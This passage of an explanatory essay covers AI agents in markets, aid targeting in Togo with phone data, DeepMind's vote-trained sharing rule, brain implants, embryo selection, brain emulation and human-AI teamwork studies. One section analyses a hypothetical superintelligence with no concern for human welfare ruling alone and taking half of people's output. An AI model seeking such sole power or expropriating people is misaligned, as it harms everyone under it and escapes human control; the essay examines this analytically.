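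Early experiments had mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend let Claude make the main decisions for a small shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that Claude failed to make a profit and made some "comically bad choices". That November, Microsoft researchers published tests of a simulated market in which 100 AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer they received, so businesses gained more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

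In another 2025 experiment, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models haggle over consumer goods and found that some models got much better deals than others. They also saw agents overspend or accept unreasonable terms. Current models are far more capable, so those mistakes are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but the differences between agents could last longer. If rich people can afford better agents, bargaining may widen the inequality that already gives some people's wishes more weight in markets.

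### The worry about concentrated power

A planner that could run a whole economy would have enormous power over the people in it. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) observes that the limits of the human brain used to restrict such power. Heads of companies and states had to delegate decisions because they depended on other people's knowledge. A ruler with a superintelligent planner would need far fewer officials and managers, and would have less to fear if they refused to cooperate.

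Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect economic centralisation to affect politics even without a state planner. Large firms can afford more lobbying, and firms whose AI answers people's questions can influence what those people believe. If AI makes people's skills less valuable, they may also invest less in the education that supports democracy. Whether this does harm depends, in their view, on how well societies can hold the powerful to account.

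One answer is to prevent anyone from having the only powerful system. Goldfarb notes that computers, the internet and mobile phones all became cheap and spread widely, and he sees no specific reason why advanced AI should not do the same. Competition among several AI models would limit what any one developer could demand. Governments could help by blocking mergers and requiring firms to let customers take their data elsewhere. But Goldfarb acknowledges that wide access would also give more people the means to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

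*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers what would happen if these safeguards failed and a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare ruled alone. Thompson argues that if it were patient and wanted what people produce, it would take only part of their output, because people who expect to lose everything produce only what they need to survive. If output fell in proportion to the share taken, the superintelligence would gain most by taking half. People would then produce half as much as before and keep half of that, leaving them with a quarter of what they once had.

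That would be better than extinction but much worse than most market economies today. The argument also holds only if human work is worth something to the superintelligence. If machines could do everything more cheaply, as many supporters of superintelligence hope, the superintelligence would lose little by taking everything people had.

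## Aid targeting in Togo and an AI-designed redistribution rule

A government can improve how people share resources without planning a whole economy, by moving money from people who would barely miss it to people who badly need it. Economists often describe the gain with a logarithm. If a person's well-being is ln(*y*), where *y* is yearly income, an extra $100 raises it by

- ln(600/500) ≈ 0.182 for someone on $500 a year
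- ln(50,100/50,000) ≈ 0.002 for someone on $50,000

The poorer person gains about 91 times as much, so moving $100 from the richer person to the poorer one raises total well-being without creating any new wealth.

This calculation assumes that the same percentage rise in income does everyone the same amount of good, and the main doubt is whether that is true. A more general formula lets the value of an extra dollar fall in proportion to 1/*y*^ρ, and the logarithm is the case where ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the $100 is worth only about 10 times as much to the poorer person. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses a ρ of 3, which makes it worth about 770,000 times as much. In 2008 Richard Layard and colleagues estimated ρ at about 1.26 from surveys of life satisfaction, which gives roughly 300. The poorer person gains more in every case, but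 surveys cannot settle exactly how much more, because a step from 4 to 5 on a satisfaction scale may not mean the same as a step from 7 to 8.

### How Togo chose whom to pay

To use this difference, a government has to know who is poor. In April 2020, Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched Novissi, a programme that sent money by mobile phone to people who had lost work in the COVID lockdowns. It first paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital, whom the government selected by the occupation on their voter registration. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, but it had no register of household incomes and could afford to pay only 29% of people in the areas it chose.

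Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this expansion:

1. An algorithm had already estimated from satellite images how wealthy each 2.4-kilometre square of the country was. The researchers averaged these estimates over Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government chose the 100 poorest.
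2. Interviewers telephoned 8,915 mobile subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers turned the answers into a poverty score.
3. With data from Togo's two phone companies, they trained a second algorithm to predict the score from patterns in each person's calls, texts and other phone use.
4. The algorithm then scored the other subscribers, and the programme paid those it ranked poorest.

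The researchers tested the method by checking how many of the poorest 29% it would miss. They also used an earlier household survey to simulate a national programme and compare phone records with an ideal register, one with up-to-date facts about every household and a perfectly calibrated formula for estimating poverty from them.

| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, simulated national programme |
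|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Ideal register | Not tested | 37% |

Phone records helped most in the rural programme. The government had already limited it to poor cantons, so ranking those cantons again worked little better than chance. Nationally, phone records were only two percentage points better than choosing whole cantons. Machine learning did improve on a simple rule of paying whoever spent least on calls and texts, which missed 68% of the poorest people in the rural test. But the machine-learning method still missed more than half of them, and even the ideal register missed over a third nationally.

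The algorithm also needs recent data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14%, almost cancelling the gain over geographic targeting.

### Who was missed

Many people were excluded before the algorithm could assess them, because recipients needed a voter card, a SIM card and access to a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. The algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but this was checked only for people with phone records.

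About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The algorithm then correctly identified 47% of the poorest. If these steps were independent, the programme reached about 14% of the poorest people in its area (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). With a perfect algorithm, it would have reached 29%. A superintelligence might have designed a simpler registration process, but reaching people without phones would still have required someone to visit them or lend them a phone.

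Later studies suggest that Togo was a favourable case. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between predicted and actual household assets, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The samples differed, and predictions are harder when everyone surveyed lives in similar conditions, as in the Afghan sample, which came from one rural province. Phone records were much worse at predicting whether people had enough to eat, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.17. This is a serious weakness in an emergency, when a government most needs to know who is going hungry.

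Phone records may work best alongside other information. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test in Afghanistan that measured how often different methods correctly ranked a very poor household below a better-off one. Rankings based on phone records were correct 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a list of assets, 78% for phone records and survey data together, and 50% for guessing. In Bangladesh, a 2025 comparison found household surveys more accurate than phone records, but phone records could be better value for national programmes that screen very large numbers of people.

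### A sharing rule designed to win votes

The government set the goal for Novissi's algorithm, which was to find the poorest people. But people often disagree about what distribution is fair, and a team at DeepMind tried letting AI learn from their votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) describe an online game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

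The difficulty was to find a rule that kept everyone contributing. Suppose that one player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and all of them contribute everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and three traditional rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian: 1.6 times what the player put in | 16 | 3.2 |
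| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of their coins the player put in | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The libertarian rule preserves the inequality. Under equal shares and the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player would do better to keep the 10 coins, which leaves less to share. These two rules differ when a player contributes only some of their coins. If one of the poorer players contributed 1 coin instead of 2, equal shares would still give that player 6 coins, while the liberal egalitarian rule would give about 3.4.

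The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how thousands of earlier players had behaved. These virtual players voted for the rule that earned them more relative to the coins they started with. Another AI system then tried different ways of dividing the fund in simulated games with them, and training reinforced those that won votes. The researchers tested the result on new players, added their data and repeated the process.

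The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When everyone started with the same amount, it rewarded generous players even more than the libertarian rule did. *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of the work, suggests that this helped people learn sooner that contributing paid off.

New players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66%, 61% and 54.5% of votes against the strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, respectively. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62% of votes against human referees, who were former players with about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won. The referees gave too little to poorer players who contributed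 a large part of what they had.

The AI designed a worse rule without data on real behaviour. When the researchers replaced the simulated players that imitated real people with ones that only maximised their own winnings, the AI produced a rule that favoured the three poorer players and neglected the richest. Real people in the richest role soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of players preferred the original rule.

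A vote in this game is weak evidence of whether people would accept such a rule in real life. Players received their coins at random, so nobody had worked for them, and they could not hide their money, move abroad or fund a campaign against the rule. They lived in Britain or the United States and earned at most £8 for playing. They did not know whether a person or an AI had set the payouts. The better-off were always outnumbered, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained to win majorities could ignore a minority. They present the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to consider, and they reject government by AI.

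### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

Both projects divided a fixed or slowly growing amount of money. Amodei hopes AI could make poor countries much richer. In his "dream scenario", their economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with the help of "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from the spread of new technologies.

At that rate, someone living on half the poverty line would cross it in four years if their income grew as fast as the economy, so growth could end most extreme poverty without any transfers. Amodei says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person within 5 to 10 years, which is slightly optimistic. Ten years of 20% growth would multiply the region's output by 6.2. If the population stayed constant, output per person would rise from his figure of about $2,000 to about $12,400,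 close to China's roughly $13,000. But the population grows by about 2.5% a year, so reaching China's level would take about 12 years.

Amodei cites East Asia as a precedent, where several economies grew by about 10% a year for decades in the late 20th century. He credits a few good decisions by planners, such as promoting exports, and concludes that greater intelligence improves such decisions. But other governments have had access to the same lessons for decades. Some could not carry out similar policies, and others had powerful supporters who would have lost from them. An AI adviser would face the same obstacles. Amodei names corruption and weak institutions among them, and adds that governments must be free to refuse the advice. He also warns that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised, since cheap labour is one of their main advantages.

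He is more hopeful about health, guessing that perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Smallpox is a good precedent, since a worldwide vaccination campaign eliminated it in the 1970s. AI could also make treatments easier to deliver, for example through a single-dose malaria vaccine. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although doctors can usually cure it cheaply if they treat it early. Polio survives mainly in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan where conflict and distrust keep vaccinators from reaching children. Inventions that need fewer visits and less cooperation would help most in such places.

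New wealth may also go mostly to people who are already well off. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, 55% of studies of AI's effect on income were positive, but 57% of those on inequality were negative. Most research on AI and well-being is theoretical, so these figures mainly reflect scholars' expectations. Distribution matters a great deal if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, because doubling a $500 income then does as much good as doubling a $50,000 one, at a hundredth of the cost.

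### Better allocation or more money?

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), by Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, helps compare the value of better information with the need for more money. It defines extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices, and uses household surveys from 34 countries with 76% of the world's extremely poor people. The researchers trained algorithms to set each household's payment from facts that officials can check, such as what a house is made of.

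Reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the population in each of these countries would cost $211 billion a year, or $52 billion if officials knew exactly how much every household consumed. Perfect information would thus save about three-quarters of the money. But to get that information, an AI would have to overcome the problems of private knowledge and false reports that any economic planner faces.

Today's AI falls far short of the savings that perfect information would allow. In Togo, payments based on satellite images alone would cost 18% more than payments based on a household survey, and adding the images to the survey would save only 6%. Even perfect information would save much less in the poorest countries, where most households fall below the poverty line and there are few people to leave out.

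The value of better targeting also depends on the shape of the well-being curve. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues modelled a cash programme in Ethiopia that could spend its budget on surveying more households, at $13 each, or on giving $100 to more households. If the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, a typical programme already had the balance about right. With ρ at 3, which gives much more weight to the very poorest, it should have spent more on surveys and less on payments.

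Sahoo and colleagues estimate that reducing extreme poverty worldwide to 1% would cost $304 billion a year. That is 0.28% of world economic output, or 0.47% of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OECD members gave $223 billion in aid in 2023. With perfect information, lifting everyone to the poverty line would cost about $86 billion, well below that amount. But existing aid also pays for things like vaccines and schools, and diverting that money could make poor people worse off in other ways.

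Extreme poverty therefore owes more to a lack of money and of the will to transfer it than to poor allocation. Rich countries could pay the full $304 billion using existing targeting methods, but even perfect targeting would achieve nothing without donors. Most of the affected countries could not fund the transfers alone, since the average cost is 16% of a country's output. Such large foreign inflows could raise exchange rates and hurt exporters, although in an experiment in rural Kenya each dollar given to villagers enlarged the local economy by about $2.50.

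A perfectly informed AI could make aid cheaper and might persuade more people to give it. Kharas, Faye and colleagues, in *End of extreme poverty*, propose to act without one. According to UDLAP's *Global Action Against Extreme Poverty*, their August 2026 proposal would start with cash transfers in a national-scale experiment. Public opinion seems favourable. In a survey in early 2026, 73.5% of respondents in nine OECD countries supported rich countries giving 0.5% of their output as aid to poor ones, which would be more than enough. But people can support aid in a survey without paying for it, and actual aid has fallen sharply since 2023, particularly from the United States.

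## Brain implants, embryo selection and brain emulation

Some supporters of superintelligence hope it would make people more intelligent as well as richer, and a few think people will have to enhance themselves to keep up with AI.

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of this view. According to *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), he argues that AI will keep improving until humans are obsolete, unless people radically enhance themselves by merging with it. Musk sees the slow connection between brains and computers as the problem, and in 2016 he founded Neuralink to speed it up with brain implants.

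Sam Altman argued in a 2017 essay that humans and AI would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, so it would be better for them to join forces. He imagined this happening through electrodes in the brain, or simply through close friendship with a chatbot.

Musk's argument works only if a faster link would let people think or act much faster. Altman's requires people and AI to want the same things. A faster link would not ensure that, since people who understand each other well still go to war.

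### How an implant reads neural signals

Neurons communicate through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to a neuron can detect them. Neuralink's implant is about the size of a coin and has roughly 1,000 electrodes on fine, flexible threads. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

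Software then estimates which movement the person intends. Suppose a neuron usually fires 20 times a second, but fires 30 times when the person tries to move a hand to the right and 10 times when they try to move it to the left. A rate of 25 suggests a gentle movement to the right. One neuron is unreliable, so the software combines many of them:

horizontal speed = *w*₁(*r*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*r*₂ − *b*₂) + …

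Here *r* is a neuron's current firing rate, *b* its usual rate, and *w* a weight that the software learns while the user tries to follow a moving cursor. A similar sum gives the vertical speed. Modern systems often replace the sum with a neural network, which also learns from examples of what the user was trying to do. Such an implant reads attempted movements, not thoughts in general.

### What patients can do

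Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. He used to operate a screen with a stick held in his mouth, and can now move a cursor by thinking about it. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 participants in January 2026, and by late November there were more than 30, including seven at the London hospital trust UCLH.

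On 25 November, Neuralink announced that US regulators had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can sell a device. People with the nerve disease ALS may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not yet approval of the implant.

Neuralink measures performance in bits per second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a user who correctly picks one square out of 1,024 every second achieves log₂(1,024), or 10 bits per second. According to Tesla North, people using an ordinary mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have done better, and one passed 10 within his first week.

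Controlling a computer through a brain implant is a huge improvement for someone who cannot hold a mouse, but a healthy person would need brain surgery to get roughly what a mouse already provides.

Other implants restore speech. University researchers reported in 2023 that one had turned a patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, a little under half the pace of a clear presentation. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that an implant in Neuralink's speech trial turned imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill. A rival company, Paradromics, has begun a trial with a Michigan woman who has difficulty speaking.

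Paradromics also reports more than 200 bits a second from its implant in sheep, using software that identified which sounds the animals were hearing from their brain signals. This figure shows how much information the electrodes can collect, not how fast a person could communicate through them.

Threads from Arbaugh's Neuralink implant came loose from his brain, and Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes still worked in 2024. Engineers adjusted the software so that he could keep using the implant. Erler and Müller list bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage among the risks of surgery. Patients also depend on the manufacturer staying in business, and some people with eye implants lost technical support when the companies that made them closed.

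### Links that avoid brain surgery

Healthy people are more likely to accept a brain-computer interface that needs no surgery, but existing non-surgical interfaces are slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested a headband that reads signals from the forehead. Users achieved less than 0.5 bits per second with it, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

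Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded, hopes to do much better without putting electrodes into brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors, and proposed to connect to neurons using molecules and to send and receive information by ultrasound. One of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro, had already engineered cells to make tiny gas-filled protein shells that ultrasound can detect. Getting a person's neurons to make such proteins would probably require gene therapy, which has its own risks.

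Several other companies have similar plans. Subsense wants users to inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and has recruited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an adviser (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) describes detecting brain activity through the skull by tracking extra blood flow to active neurons. In principle the method can record a million points, each less than a millimetre across, whereas 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001% of the brain. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and blood flow takes seconds to respond to activity that lasts milliseconds.

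A superintelligence could plausibly help with all of these designs, since they raise hard problems in physics, chemistry and signal processing. However, a better link would not necessarily make anyone more intelligent.

### Ten bits a second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action run at only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes two words a second. English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, which gives

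2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s

Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate thinking from movement, in case slow fingers explained the low rates. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised the one in front of him in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion at memorising strings of zeros and ones managed about 5 bits a second. Some other estimates are higher, such as 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects, but all are far below the billion bits a second that the senses take in.

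If the limit lies inside the brain, a faster link adds little. Zheng and Meister quote Musk's complaint that "you just can't communicate through your fingers", but predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, no faster than he could manage by telephone. The investment firm Social Capital uses the same figure to argue the opposite, comparing the brain to a fibre-optic connection that can reply only through a 1990s modem. That would be a good reason for an upgrade if the fingers or mouth were the bottleneck, but the contests suggest that the bottleneck is thought.

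Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by Zimmer (2024), says that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would raise the rate enormously. But he finds the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and conscious thought matters most for keeping up with AI.

Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, objects that the number measures little of what a person experiences. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, but the player also sees, moves and has fun. A paralysed player who could only say "left" or "right" would miss most of that. This is a strong argument for implants that restore movement or sight, but it does not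 show that implants would help healthy people think faster.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out a more important gap: all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be many times faster, since attention and working memory also limit conscious choice. A patient who communicated new ideas several times faster than people talk would be good evidence of a faster stream. So far, the best results for cursor control with implants are close to those of people using a mouse.

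Even a tenfold gain would not let people keep up. The prose version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading at 45 bits a second, the fastest reading speed in Zheng and Meister's table, would need more than three months without sleep to finish it, assuming 300 words a page. Amodei's powerful AI would run as millions of copies, each much faster than a person.

The link might instead do some of the thinking, for example by supplying extra memory or ready-made skills. Jiang argues that nobody could simply copy a pianist's skill into another brain, because the skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Electrical stimulation might help people learn faster, though, and Jiang leaves open whether it could transfer factual knowledge. A superintelligence might work out how a particular brain stores facts, but it would probably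 have to run many experiments on that brain first. If the AI did the thinking and passed on only its conclusions, the result would resemble using AI on a screen.

A better brain-computer link would also raise problems of consent and responsibility. An implant that reads more of the brain can pick up words a person has decided not to say, so Jiang argues that users should confirm a decoded thought before the system treats it as theirs. Erler and Müller worry that employers or armies could pressure people into using these devices. They also ask who would be responsible if an automatic thought triggered a harmful command.

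### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection would make the next generation more intelligent without changing anyone alive now. In fertility treatment, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

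In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much this could achieve. The expected gain in IQ points can be written as

gain = *k* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

*k* is how far the best of a group lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred. Fifteen points is the standard deviation of IQ, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. We divide by two because siblings vary genetically about half as much as the whole population does.

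If the score predicts half of the variation, the spread among embryos is 7.5 points and the best of ten gains 11.5 (1.54 × 7.5). Testing a hundred embryos would raise the gain only to 18.8. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the quality of the score:

| Share of IQ variation predicted | Best of 3 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 13.5% | 3.3 points | 6.0 points |
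| 50% | 6.3 points | 11.5 points |

Real scores predict well under 50% of the variation. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average one. In 2024, *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect, was promising a gain of more than six points. That would require a score that predicts about 13.5% of the variation, according to the formula.

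Many couples would gain less, because they often have fewer than ten usable embryos and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth. Genetic scores are also less accurate for comparing siblings than for comparing people from different families, because the scores partly reflect the homes that parents provide, which siblings share. They are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, who are underrepresented in the research.

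Better genetic scores for intelligence depend mainly on data. In 2022, researchers used DNA from 5.4 million people to build a score that predicts about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. No comparable collection combines DNA with good intelligence tests. A superintelligence could learn more from existing records, but someone would probably still have to test many people.

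Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more radical method, in which scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use those to make new embryos, and repeat the process. They estimated that five rounds would add at most 65 IQ points. Biologists have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells but have not yet managed this in humans, though AI could help. The first children born this way would still have unusual combinations of genes and be part of an experiment they had not agreed to.

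Any form of embryo selection means waiting about twenty years for the child to grow up. A child conceived on the day powerful AI arrived would still be under ten when Amodei's 5 to 10 years ended. The method therefore cannot help people keep up with AI in the near future, though it could still benefit the child.

Parents would be choosing for someone who cannot consent, and genes that raise intelligence may affect other traits. Amodei raises a similar concern that screening out mental illness could accidentally remove good traits, although he notes that recent studies suggest the risk may have been overstated. Access would also be unequal at first. Heliospect was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000, on top of the cost of fertility treatment.

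### Improving the brains of living adults

Amodei expects neuroscience to speed up as much as the rest of biology. He thinks that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, this would cure most mental illness and make it "probably also possible to improve various cognitive functions across the board". He does not estimate how large the improvement would be.

Amodei expects progress from new drugs, finer tools for measuring and stimulating neurons, better theories of the brain, and AI coaching. AI research may help with the theories, because scientists can examine every connection in an artificial network but have to cut into an animal to study its brain. He mentions one mechanism that researchers found in AI systems and later rediscovered in the brains of mice.

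He cites caffeine and modafinil, which already help people stay alert or focused, as evidence that drugs can improve healthy minds. But keeping a tired person awake is much easier than making a rested one more intelligent. If a simple chemical change could greatly improve thinking, we might expect evolution to have made it already. It may not have done so because the change would have used too much energy when food was scarce. Using more energy matters less now.

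Researchers could quickly test whether such a drug works, because people can take an intelligence test the same day. Detecting a gain of 5 IQ points (a third of a standard deviation) would take about 144 people per group, by the rule of thumb from drug trials. But harm might take years to appear, and regulators would tolerate little of it in healthy people.

Drugs compare well with the other methods on access and consent. Most are cheap to make once invented, and adults can decide for themselves whether to take them and stop if they dislike the effects. That choice would be less free if employers expected their employees to take them.

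### Copying a brain into software

Brain emulation, the most radical proposal, means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. The copy would at first be no more intelligent than the original. But if it ran 100 times faster, it could do a year's thinking in less than four days, and engineers could duplicate it or modify it without surgery. Emulation is therefore the only enhancement discussed here that could bring a human mind up to the speed of powerful AI.

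Brain emulation would require a scan of the brain, a model of how its parts behave, and a computer fast enough to run the model. Scanning has advanced furthest in small animals. To map a brain, researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. In 2024 an international team published a map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Correcting the AI's mistakes took about 33 years of combined human work, which better AI could greatly reduce.

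The largest adult brain that anyone has mapped completely, neuron by neuron, is the fruit fly's. Researchers at Harvard and Google have mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contains about 150 million connections. Imaging it took about 11 months and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of images. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so a single microscope working at that pace would need more than a million years to image it. A superintelligence might design a much faster method, but factories would then have to build the equipment in large numbers.

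A wiring map also does not show how the brain works. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce all of its behaviour, partly because the map does not show how strongly each connection acts. In 2024, however, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model from the fly's wiring that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. To copy a particular person, a model would also have to capture that person's memories and character, which may depend on details that electron microscopes miss.

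Storing the finished copy of a brain should be easy. Zheng and Meister calculate that describing the strength of all of the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain would take at most 50 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain vary much more. *Artificial Stupidity* cites Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the supercomputer LineShine could run about 20 brains. But a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons in detail would take about 10²² operations a second, some 4,500 times LineShine's speed.

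Amodei thinks brain emulation is almost certainly possible in principle, but he expects it to take longer than 5 to 10 years even with powerful AI, because of technical and social obstacles. If he is right, AI would be ahead of people for years before emulation could help them catch up.

The scanning methods used so far destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would die. The copy would remember agreeing to the procedure and would probably say it was the same person. It would say this whether or not the person had survived, so asking it could not settle the question. Even a volunteer who accepted this might have no say over what happened next, since whoever controlled the computer could run a thousand copies or pause them all. Early copies might also be faulty and suffer, and engineers would have to decide whether switching one off counted as repairing it or killing it.

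## Does working with AI make people more capable?

Most people who use AI do so through a screen, without surgery or changes to their brains. The hope that computers could strengthen human thought in this way is older than the personal computer. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who soon afterwards invented the mouse, proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He thought this ability belonged to a system made up of a person and their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was much slower. He reasoned that if a worse tool could hold back a person's thinking, a better one could advance it.

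By Engelbart's standard, anyone who solves a problem with a computer's help has become more capable. Erler and Müller are stricter and call something an enhancement only if it changes how a person functions. A calculator doesn't qualify, because it does the arithmetic itself without improving the user's. Their broader term, "intellectual augmentation", covers both enhancements and tools like calculators.

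The claim that AI makes people more capable can therefore mean at least three things:

- **Assistance:** a person does better with AI than without it.
- **Synergy:** a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.
- **Learning:** a person who has worked with AI does better afterwards without it.

A calculator assists people with arithmetic, but there is no synergy if they only check its sums by hand, and people who rely on it may forget how to do long division.

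### Pairs of people and AI

There is strong evidence that people perform better with AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people scored 0.64 standard deviations higher with AI than alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. But the human-AI pairs scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below whichever partner was better alone, so there was no average synergy. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of sixty years of hopes for such partnerships, calls this a "performance paradox".

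Two experiments from the same research team help explain the result. Both used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI, and people made the final decision:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the people's, exactly one of the two would be right for about half of the hotel reviews, and the result would depend on which one the person trusted. The figures imply that people chose correctly in about six out of ten of these cases, while always trusting the AI would have been right in seven out of ten. With the birds, they chose correctly almost nine times out of ten. People who know a subject well seem better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

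The wider data fit this explanation. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. This is a bad sign for partnerships with a superintelligence, which would be better than people at almost everything.

Nearly all of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the evidence to cover generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and checking samples of the agents' work. Across 420 papers, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although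 this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

Doctors can become more accurate with an AI's help yet remain less accurate than the AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, the counts in the paper imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

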